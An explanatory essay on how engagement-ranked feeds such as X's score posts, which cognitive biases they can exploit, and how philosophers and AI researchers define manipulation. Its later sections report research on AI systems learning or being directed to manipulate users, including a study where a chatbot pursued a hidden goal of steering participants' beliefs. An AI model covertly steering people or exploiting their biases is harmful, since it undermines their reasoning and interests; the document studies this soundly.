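# Recommender systems and cognitive biases: how fast feeds profile people, and when their influence is manipulation

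## How a feed ranked for engagement works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a pool, using predictions about that person. Recommender systems fill TikTok's For You page, the default timeline on X (formerly Twitter), YouTube's home screen and the product suggestions of online shops. The pool can hold many millions of items, but a person will see only a few dozen in a sitting, so the order matters a great deal. Most large social platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement. Engagement is measured behaviour on the platform, such as watch time, clicks, likes, replies and session length.

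Companies favour engagement as a target because they can measure it for every visitor, and because the advertising that pays for most feeds earns more when people stay longer. But engagement may not reflect what people want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two can differ, as when someone means to go to bed but watches another ten videos. Critics of engagement ranking say that it rewards content that relies on mental shortcuts, and that the software learns within minutes what a person is susceptible to. Judging these criticisms requires some knowledge of what the software computes.

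### One refresh, step by step

X is the best-documented case, because the company has released parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the 2023 version as a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use.

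When a person opens the app or pulls down to refresh, the software first gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the version X released in September 2025 collects about 1,700 posts per request. Some come from accounts the person follows, and the rest come from strangers. The software finds the strangers' posts through models of the person's interests, one of which sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old.

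The software next adds information about the viewer to the request, and information about each candidate post, such as its author and topic. According to X's notes from May 2026, the information about the viewer includes the topics they follow, their IP address, mutual follows and a history of what the feed has already served them.

Next, a machine-learning model trained on records of past behaviour predicts how likely this viewer is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The 2025 version made 15 such predictions per post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, counts about sixty by August 2026. Several of these are for unwelcome actions such as muting, blocking and reporting, and one is for how many seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

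A single score has to come out of all these numbers. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the company has given that action. The software ranks posts by score, after some adjustments. In the August 2026 code, an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent. The software picks 50 posts and displays 35, with the extras there to replace any that a later safety check removes.

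In the last step, the person scrolls past one post, lingers on another and replies to a third, and the software records each response. These responses join the person's recent history, which the model uses for its next predictions, so a feed can shift during a single sitting while the model stays the same. The shift is not quite instant on X, where JOPR found that a refresh within three minutes can reuse the same pool of scored posts. Later, engineers also retrain the model on the pooled records of many users.

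Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe this loop in general terms. The software chooses an action and the user responds, which both reveals something about the user and determines the reward for the software's choice. The weighted score fits this account because it is an expected reward, a sum of probabilities times values. Data improve the probabilities, while the designers set the values. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction in X's code, treating the predictions as a forecast and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

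### Two posts and three weights

Suppose a feed predicts three actions, and its owner weights a like at 1, a share at 5 and a reply at 10. Two posts are candidates for the top of one reader's feed. In Post A, someone claims that people from the reader's home town are the rudest in the country. Post B is a guide for tenants on getting a deposit back from a landlord.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
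|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 1.07 | | 0.35 |

Post A scores three times as high as Post B, and nearly all of its score comes from the chance that the reader will reply to object. Suppose a pollster asked viewers the next day, and 2 in 100 were glad to have seen Post A, compared with 60 in 100 for Post B. The formula has no term for whether viewers are glad to have seen a post, so it would rank Post A first even if its forecasts were perfectly accurate.

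The same predictions about the same reader can put the two posts in either order, depending on the weight the company gives to replies. If that weight is w, Post A scores 0.07 + 0.10w and Post B scores 0.25 + 0.01w. The scores are equal at w = 2. Post B ranks first below that, and Post A ranks first above it.

A pattern similar to Post A's appears on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds on the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. Because the study compared the feeds as X served them, it cannot show whether the gathering of candidates, the predictions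 or the weights caused this.

### The weights that Twitter and X have published

In 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula. A reply carried a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. Narayanan explained that Twitter kept the weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusts them often, and the company had already revised the file once by the time he wrote.

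Those figures are out of date. The September 2025 release contained 30 weights, all with a default of 0.0 because the working values were kept elsewhere. X published a rewritten system in January 2026, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that readers could follow its structure and still not see how the software evaluates content. X released the working weights on August 13, 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian site SecurityLab. The weight for a like stayed at 0.5 and the weight for a reply fell to 5, while copying a post's link was weighted at 20 and reporting a post at −234. X has kept adjusting the weights since. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, put the like at 0.708 in early December 2026 and "not interested" at −55.72, down from −43.2 in August.

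As JOPR points out, the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. If a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points in that viewer's feed, which a 4.7 per cent chance of a like would offset. It is therefore a mistake to say that copying a link is worth forty likes, as Antipov's headline does, or that one report cancels 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, a claim that circulated on X in August. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably, so a high weight is weak evidence that the company values the action.

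Li and Gao are more concerned about the ranker adding reactions together than about the weights it gives them. When reactions are added, many of one kind can make up for a lack of another, so a post can rank high on quick likes and retweets alone. They rebuilt X's ranker, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election and tried 2,083 other sets of weights. Of these, 74.3 per cent did worse on their measure, which compares the exposure of low-credibility and high-credibility sources. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. At a strict setting, it cut the low-credibility sources' share of exposure by about 8 per cent. These results come from a simulation, and the rule did not push down posts whose individual claims were misleading.

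Their rule is based on the idea that a reply shows reflection, because it takes reading and composing. According to the Stanford study, giving replies heavy weight helps fill feeds with provocation. Both can be right, since some replies are patient corrections and others are furious retorts, and the formula gives them the same weight.

### Implicit and explicit signals

An explicit signal is something the user deliberately tells the system, such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not Interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that the system's designers treat as evidence of how interested the user is, such as lingering on a video, skipping it or watching it twice. Replies don't fit neatly into either category, because they are deliberate but addressed to another person. Someone who writes "this is nonsense" under a post isn't asking for more posts like it, but a ranking model may count the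 reply as a request for more.

Explicit signals are scarce, and people sometimes give them for reasons other than interest, such as courtesy to a friend. Implicit signals are plentiful but harder to interpret, since a pause can mean interest, disgust or an interruption. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula appeared to leave out dwell time, the time a viewer spends on a post. He argued that optimising for implicit actions amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". X now includes dwell time, and the August 2026 weights give each predicted second 0.004 points, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

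Short-video feeds rely far more heavily on watch time, mostly because of their format. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, and the viewer has to act to end it, so the system can measure watch time for every video even if the viewer never presses a button. A person who gets through a hundred clips in half an hour and likes three of them also supplies a hundred watch times. The system can attribute each watch time to a single video with little doubt, whereas a text timeline shows several posts at once. Because the clips are short, it also gets each measurement within seconds.

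Watch time is also a distorted measure of interest. Counting raw seconds favours long videos, which is a reason to look at the share of a clip that people finish. Autoplay adds seconds that people watch more out of inertia than interest.

### Heuristics and cognitive biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually saves effort and sometimes misleads. In a strange town, choosing the busy restaurant over the empty one is a good rule, but it can fail if the owner seats friends in the window to make the place look popular. Burr and colleagues point out that shortcuts approximate good decisions in the settings where people normally use them, and can go wrong elsewhere. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a standard of good reasoning, often the product of a heuristic. Because systematic errors lean the same way, they leave a pattern across many users that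 a statistical model can extract, whereas random errors largely cancel out. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, note that psychologists now credit some biases with making learning and decisions more efficient.

Seven cognitive biases come up repeatedly in arguments about feeds. Present bias is the extra weight people give to what is immediate, at the expense of plans they made earlier and will endorse again tomorrow. Default effects are the tendency to stay with whatever happens if one does nothing, as with autoplay. Anchoring is the influence of the first piece of information a person meets on their later judgements. Schedl and colleagues give the example of a shop that lists an expensive item first so that the next ones look cheap. Social proof, which they discuss as conformity bias, is the tendency to take other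 people's behaviour as a guide, which makes people more likely to click on what many others have clicked.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like something more just because we have encountered it repeatedly. Attention to threat and outrage is the tendency to notice danger, insults and wrongdoing before calmer material, which is a sensible reflex when the danger is nearby. Sunk cost keeps people going because of the time or money they have already put in, as when someone opens an app only to preserve a 200-day streak.

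### Exploitation that nobody designed

A feed can exploit these biases even if no engineer knows about them. Suppose some posts open with an alarming claim, and people linger on them for an extra second or two. The training data now contain a correlation between certain words or images and longer viewing. After retraining, the model predicts longer viewing for similar posts, so the feed ranks them higher. More people see them and linger, which supplies more data of the same kind. The code doesn't mention fear, but the feed gives more exposure to whatever raises the score, and a bias can raise it.

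Schedl and colleagues describe a simpler version of the loop. People are more likely to pick items near the top of a list because of their position. Those clicks become part of the next model's training data, so part of what looks like users' taste is a result of the previous ranking.

Interfaces can come to exploit cognitive biases in the same way. Companies test design variants on samples of users and keep the one that scores best on a chosen metric. Burr and colleagues recall that Google chose its link colour this way from 41 shades of blue. A team that tests autoplay against a play button and judges by session length may end up exploiting the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preset option, without knowing about it.

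Posters also respond to the ranking. If replies raise a post's rank, some people will write posts designed to get replies. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X says the ranking stops counting predicted replies to labelled posts. Mick could not tell from the public code whether this change was turned on. The labels suggest X had noticed that a formula meant to promote conversation was promoting posts that bait people into replying.

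The same calculation also raises the ranking of a clear tutorial that people watch to the end. Reinforcement promotes whatever holds attention, and how much of that attention is due to bias has to be measured case by case.

### Prediction, profit and manipulation

Three claims about feeds need different evidence, though people often treat them as one: that a system predicts behaviour well, that it profits from biases, and that it manipulates people.

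Prediction is the easiest to check, by comparing the forecasts with what people then did. But accurate forecasts don't show why people did it. A model may predict with great accuracy that a retired cyclist will watch cycling videos, even if no mental shortcut or weakness plays a part in the cyclist's choice.

Showing that a system profits from biases requires evidence that some of the engagement depends on them, such as a drop in engagement when autoplay is off or like counts are hidden. The survey of 715 X users only suggests this, since some people may engage with posts they disagree with because they want to argue. A system can also profit from biases without predicting well. A site that autoplays the same videos in the same order for everyone can gain from default effects without profiling anyone.

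Whether influence counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition, which philosophers dispute. Newspapers have long put their most striking story at the top of the front page, where its position and the alarm it causes help sell it, but few readers would say that the front page manipulates them.

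## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Philosophers usually place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion influences a person through reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Coercion leaves the person without an acceptable alternative, as when a robber demands a wallet at gunpoint. Other kinds of influence besides manipulation also fall between the two, such as wearing a good suit to a job interview, which gives the interviewer very little evidence of what the applicant is like from day to day.

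The example of dressing up comes from *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026). Noggle separates what manipulation is from when and why it is wrong, but the answers constrain each other. Anyone who counts all influence except persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also thinks manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that dressing up is wrong. Philosophers can avoid this by narrowing the definition or by accepting that some manipulation is harmless. The accounts that people apply to feeds differ partly in which of these approaches they take.

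### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, which is why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but not when they have given in to a threat.

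Cognitive biases matter in this account because they help keep an influence hidden. A high price at the top of a list works best on a shopper who hasn't noticed its effect. The three authors think information technology is unusually well suited to this kind of influence. Data about people's behaviour reveal their weaknesses, the interface can change for each person, and people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it.

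The account plausibly distinguishes manipulative advertisements from others. If a doctor's contact details appear on a health website, visitors can see what the advertisement is for and why it is there. But if the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertisement appears only to people whom software flags as possibly depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst, Susser and colleagues would condemn it as manipulative, even if every word of it were true.

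The best-known difficulty is the open guilt trip. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Even if Janice knows exactly what her father is doing and why, it still looks like manipulation. Klenk adds the case of a woman, an expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

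Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly guilt or tempt others are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. The manipulation fails because a target who knows about the influence can weigh it with everything else. This explanation fits a father who pretends to be discussing flight prices, but it fits less well if he would happily admit what he is doing. It also doesn't explain the marketing expert, whose knowledge gave her little protection.

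Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. On that account, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's vanity has not manipulated him if the buyer notices, even though the salesman would have done the same with a less observant customer. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to the target and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. Susser and colleagues' distinction between attempted and successful manipulation answers part of this objection, because the salesman made the attempt in either case. They also deny that a simple notice would be enough, because a person would need to understand who is exerting the influence and by what strategy, which is hard to do while scrolling through a feed.

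### Trickery and mistakes

In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should give most attention to what matters most for their decision. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The account can also include open influence, such as a guilt trip that produces more guilt than the situation warrants.

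But the father in Barnhill's example sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Whether he is manipulating her depends on which standard we use. Noggle's 1996 paper used the influencer's own standard, by which the father is not manipulating her. Others, such as the philosopher Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, by which he is manipulating her if her guilt really is excessive. A recommender system has no opinion about how guilty or worried anyone should be, so only an objective standard could apply to it directly.

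The standard for attention is the most useful part of this account for feeds. Suppose a feed shows someone thirty accurate reports of burglaries in a week because he watches each one to the end. Although none of the reports deceives him, he may come to think about burglary far more than the risk on his quiet street warrants, and overestimate how common it is.

Nagging is a problem for the trickery account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times hasn't tricked anyone, and the parent who finally buys it may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) proposes the Mistake Account, in which all forms of manipulation work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement, as when the parent buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea.

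Pressure may not always work this way. A parent might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case the nagging has succeeded without causing a mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has also questioned whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation. People often experience manipulation as a violation, which isn't usually how they experience making a mistake.

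Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, describes a familiar experience with feeds better than trickery or hiddenness does, because someone who stays up for ten more videos may know what is happening. But a good novel can also keep people up too late, and few would say that its author manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes manipulation as influence that *operates by* inducing a mistake, which suggests a way to tell the cases apart. A feature such as autoplay would be manipulative if it stopped holding people's attention when they stuck to their own judgement. If it would hold their attention just as well, their lapses are a side effect.

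### Too little reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2016 that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection. Under this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree, and an influence can be manipulative even if it involves nothing hidden or false.

Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025), not to be confused with Noggle's book of the same title, begins with eight test cases. In one, a social media platform uses AI to learn which videos each user is likely to click on and builds personal feeds to maximise engagement. Some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. In another, a father reminds his adult child that he may not live much longer, to get the child to visit. Sunstein wants to define manipulation before deciding when it is wrong, since a doctor might manipulate a patient to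 protect the patient's health. He offers two accounts and doubts that any single definition will cover everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for his main practical proposal, a legal right against some forms of manipulation.

The reflection test might count much ordinary advertising as manipulation. A poster of friends laughing on a beach with a soft drink, for example, does little to engage anyone's capacity for reflection. Some critics would agree that such advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. But the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected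 a large body of evidence that its critics greatly overestimate its power. A test that counts every cheerful poster as manipulative would also seem to count frightening pictures on cigarette packets, which many people consider a fair way to remind smokers of what they already know.

The word "sufficiently" allows the definition to require less reflection for buying a cheap drink than for taking out a mortgage, but someone then has to decide how much reflection each decision deserves. Klenk objects that the definition implicitly relies on a theory of proper influence, which should come in only later, to judge whether a given case of manipulation is wrong.

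Feeds also make it hard to say what counts as one decision. Choosing whether to watch another twenty-second video is trivial, and it would be odd to demand much reflection about it, but two hundred such choices can take up an evening. A feed might therefore pass the test for each video but fail it for the evening as a whole.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons for doing so. Influence can therefore be manipulative even when such reasons exist. A salesman who knows that a car suits a customer's needs is still manipulating the customer if he appeals to their vanity just because that sells more cars.

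Klenk's account easily covers open manipulation. Janice's father may really be afraid, and his fear may even be a reason for her to stay at home. On Klenk's view, he still manipulates her if he tells her about his fear simply because doing so works, and would have told her whether or not it showed her a reason to stay.

Klenk originally called such influence "careless", but the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully, so Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls it "indifferent" instead. He also looks to the function of the influence rather than the influencer's intention. A website design that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever any particular designer intended. YouTube's "watch next" recommendations have the function of keeping people watching, and an aim of showing viewers their reasons to watch does not help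 explain why those videos are selected.

The account's breadth is again a problem. Klenk discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects such arguments to win the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them. By the same reasoning, a shop manipulates its customers if it picks a truthful advertisement only because that advertisement sold the most in a test, and a feed manipulates a delighted cyclist if it shows them cycling videos only because of the predicted watch time.

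Klenk replies that manipulation is not always wrong in itself. Parents often influence small children without giving them reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible. He also concedes that recognising manipulation without making the category too broad remains a challenge, though he is discussing generative AI, not feeds. His reply is consistent, but it makes the label less informative. If nearly every feed ranked for engagement is manipulative, calling TikTok manipulative gives nobody a reason to object to it without a further argument about harm or consent.

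### Influence that nobody intends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether software can manipulate people when nobody intends it to. Its example is an algorithm that tests different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever raises engagement. The algorithm may end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so a feed's influence counts only if somebody intended it. A philosopher could also drop the requirement of intention, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Klenk's account applies to the system directly, since a ranking can be indifferent to reasons without having a mind. Another option, mentioned in the encyclopedia, is to trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

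It is doubtful that manipulation requires a conscious intention, even in people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. In an example from Kate Manne, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is manipulating them without consciously wanting to. Small children can also manipulate their parents long before they can form a complicated plan.

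Baron's view fits a company that ranks by engagement well. The company wants people to stay and uses software to find what keeps them there. Engineers who don't know that anxious viewers are staying longest are careless at worst. Once staff have seen the evidence and decided to leave the ranking alone, they are knowingly profiting from the anxiety, though they may still not be aiming to cause it. A company's internal documents are the place to look for what it knew and when.

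### Four axes for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats manipulation by AI as a combination of four axes that researchers might measure: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper explains why each axis is hard to use and doesn't propose a formula for combining them.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, in which nodes stand for the system's decisions, relevant features of the world and the reward, and arrows show which of these affect which. The system has an incentive to control a feature if a path runs from its decisions through that feature to its reward. In a feed, a path might run from tonight's videos through the viewer's mood to tomorrow's watch time.

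But an incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because a system with little data or poor training may never learn to act on it. An untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, even without an incentive. The diagram also requires researchers to separate a person's beliefs, preferences and moods into distinct nodes, though the system may not represent people that way.

Intent is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. On one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can make sense of the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some goal. This implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer one way to make the definition precise, in which a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. Ashton offers another,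 which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Both are hard to apply without knowing what the system expects and values, and many systems contain no explicit record of this.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a behavioural test for intent. Researchers could change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose engineers arranged for alarming videos to stop lengthening sessions, retrained the ranking model and found that it no longer favoured those videos. This would show that the earlier preference was no accident, but not that the model contained anything like the idea of a frightened viewer. Almost any competent ranking model would pass the test. But if the definition of manipulation left out intent, a system that made one harmful recommendation while trying things at random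 would count as manipulative.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it and don't agree. But coercion doesn't seem the right word for Janice's case, since she can still get on the plane. It is also unclear what people would have to know. Someone may know that a feed is personalised but not that it measures pauses, or know about the pauses but not what the model has inferred from them. Asking users what they know is unreliable, since they may misunderstand the system or say yes because the question suggested it. Even engineers don't fully understand what their models do.

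Richens and colleagues define an action as harmful to someone if the person would have been better off overall without it. Comparing people with their earlier selves is a poor test of this, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they learn something from the news. The alternative is to ask how they would have changed without the recommender system. But "without" could mean with a random feed, a reverse-chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all, and each gives a different answer. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, which is bound to be controversial when the changes are political.

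If the definition of manipulation didn't require harm, it would cover almost any useful influence. Software that picks mathematics exercises would count, for example, because it is supposed to change what students believe.

Carroll and colleagues find some evidence that real recommender systems have learned manipulative behaviour. The spread of angry posts and clickbait is what one would expect if ranking models had learned to favour them, and companies have had to demote them deliberately. But users' posting habits and the structure of social networks could also explain much of this. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that nobody can rule out unintended manipulation by AI.

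### Definitions written for systems that argue

More recent AI research has concentrated on chatbots. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model. They define rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The definition draws on Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Noggle without choosing between them.

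They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide freely, and they think manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in ways that harm their interests. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

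The study had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one answer, while a control group read information cards. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and used changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a system can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

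The distinction between process and outcome applies to feeds too, but the method doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues use "AI" to mean large language models, which write the messages people read, whereas a feed mostly selects what other people have made. Counting manipulative cues in the videos on someone's screen would measure the videos' creators as well as the ranking. It could also miss the effect of the selection itself, as in the example of thirty accurate burglary reports. To study a feed's process, researchers need to look at why it showed this person these items, in this order and quantity.

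### The case for the feeds

Defenders of recommender systems can accept most of these definitions but deny that an ordinary feed meets them. Matching content to taste is a service because nobody can look through millions of videos, and a cyclist whose feed shows cycling videos spends less time searching. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg defended Facebook's data collection similarly, writing that people who have to see advertisements want them to be relevant. Susser and colleagues quote him and answer that the same data also reveal people's weaknesses, so personalisation isn't an unqualified good. This is a reason to be careful with the data, but it doesn't show that any particular recommendation exploits a weakness.

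A second defence is that every way of presenting things influences people. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, favours people who post often. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reply, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the need for some order doesn't justify choosing one because it exploits people's weaknesses. But Jones's shove is wrong largely because of what it does to his rival, and a company can deliberately choose an order that makes its users better off.

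Defenders also point out that people choose to come back. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically leaves the choice to its target, and so doesn't take away the person's autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, critics who say that feeds reduce autonomy need evidence of that loss as well as of manipulation.

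Returning to an app is good evidence that people get something from it, but weaker evidence that they are glad to return, because people who have tried and failed to quit also return. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. People could also agree to influence in advance, for example by asking a feed to get them more interested in mathematics. These steps would help distinguish influence people want from influence imposed on them, though a company that earns money from people's time has a reason not to ask, or not to act on the answers.

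### The weight-loss clips

Suppose a woman called Ana is scrolling through short videos. She watches a clip about losing weight to the end, and later does the same with another. She never likes these clips or follows their creators. If a friend asked, she would say she isn't interested in dieting and doesn't want to be. The feed ranks by predicted watch time, so it shows her more weight-loss clips, and they soon make up a large part of what she sees.

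| Account | Is Ana's feed manipulating her? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if someone intends to exploit a weakness covertly | What Ana understands about the feed, and what the company's staff were aiming at |
| Induced mistakes (Noggle) | Yes, if the feed holds her by means of a mistake | Whether she watches against her own judgement, or with exaggerated worry about her weight |
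| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Probably, to some degree | Whether the app gives her a real occasion to decide about the topic |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Whether anything besides predicted watch time explains the selection |
| Four axes (Carroll and colleagues) | There is an incentive to hold her attention, and the rest is open | Whether the system adapts to keep its influence, what she knows, and how she would fare with another feed |
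| Process and outcome (Akbulut and colleagues) | Only if the selection deliberately gets around her reasoning | Why the system chose the clips, and whether her beliefs or behaviour changed for the worse |

Changing one fact shows how much these accounts differ. Suppose the app clearly explains that it measures pauses and that Ana's pauses are bringing the clips. She understands this and keeps pausing. Susser and colleagues would say that any attempt to manipulate her has failed, because the influence is no longer hidden. Klenk's verdict would stay the same, because the system still selects clips without regard to her reasons. The case for calling it manipulation in Noggle's sense may even be stronger, since she now knows why the clips appear and still watches them, though she says she doesn't want them.

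Suppose instead that Ana is a nurse whose patients keep asking about these diets. She watches to answer their questions, and she disowns the interest only because she thinks of it as work. Then she is making no mistake, and the feed isn't exploiting a weakness. On Klenk's account, the feed is still manipulating her. That is hard to accept unless one remembers that he doesn't use "manipulation" as a criticism.

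Or suppose the company shows a clip only if viewers like Ana say in surveys that they were glad to have seen it. This would weaken Klenk's charge, because something closer to people's reasons would now partly explain why a clip was chosen. But being glad to have seen a clip isn't the same as having had a good reason to watch it. And if Ana doesn't know about the surveys or the pauses, the influence is as hidden as before.

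Some of these definitions are also easier to check than others. Researchers could check Klenk's condition from the ranking code and the company's design documents without speaking to Ana. To apply Susser and colleagues' definition, they would need to know what she understands and what the staff intended. Noggle's definition depends on what Ana thinks while she is watching, and whether she later disowns the clips is imperfect evidence of that. She might disown them because she watched them against her better judgement, or because she is embarrassed to admit she enjoys them. Researchers could use an automated account that pauses on the same clips to measure how quickly the feed responds, but not to find out which explanation is true.

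## Formal models: when more engagement leaves users worse off

Ana's viewing record cannot show whether she enjoys the weight-loss clips or watches them against her own judgement. A formal model can define this ambiguity precisely and identify the conditions under which a company that relies on such records will make its users worse off. Finding out whether any real feed meets those conditions requires evidence from real people.

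### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach. Like the host, the company in their model wants to make people happy, but it can see only how long users stay, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

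The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. The user views items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.
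- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from the rest of the session.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.

A session then has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested. Each item has a 1 − q chance of ending this phase, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as rolling a six with a die takes six throws on average. Each item in this phase is worth v − W to the user.

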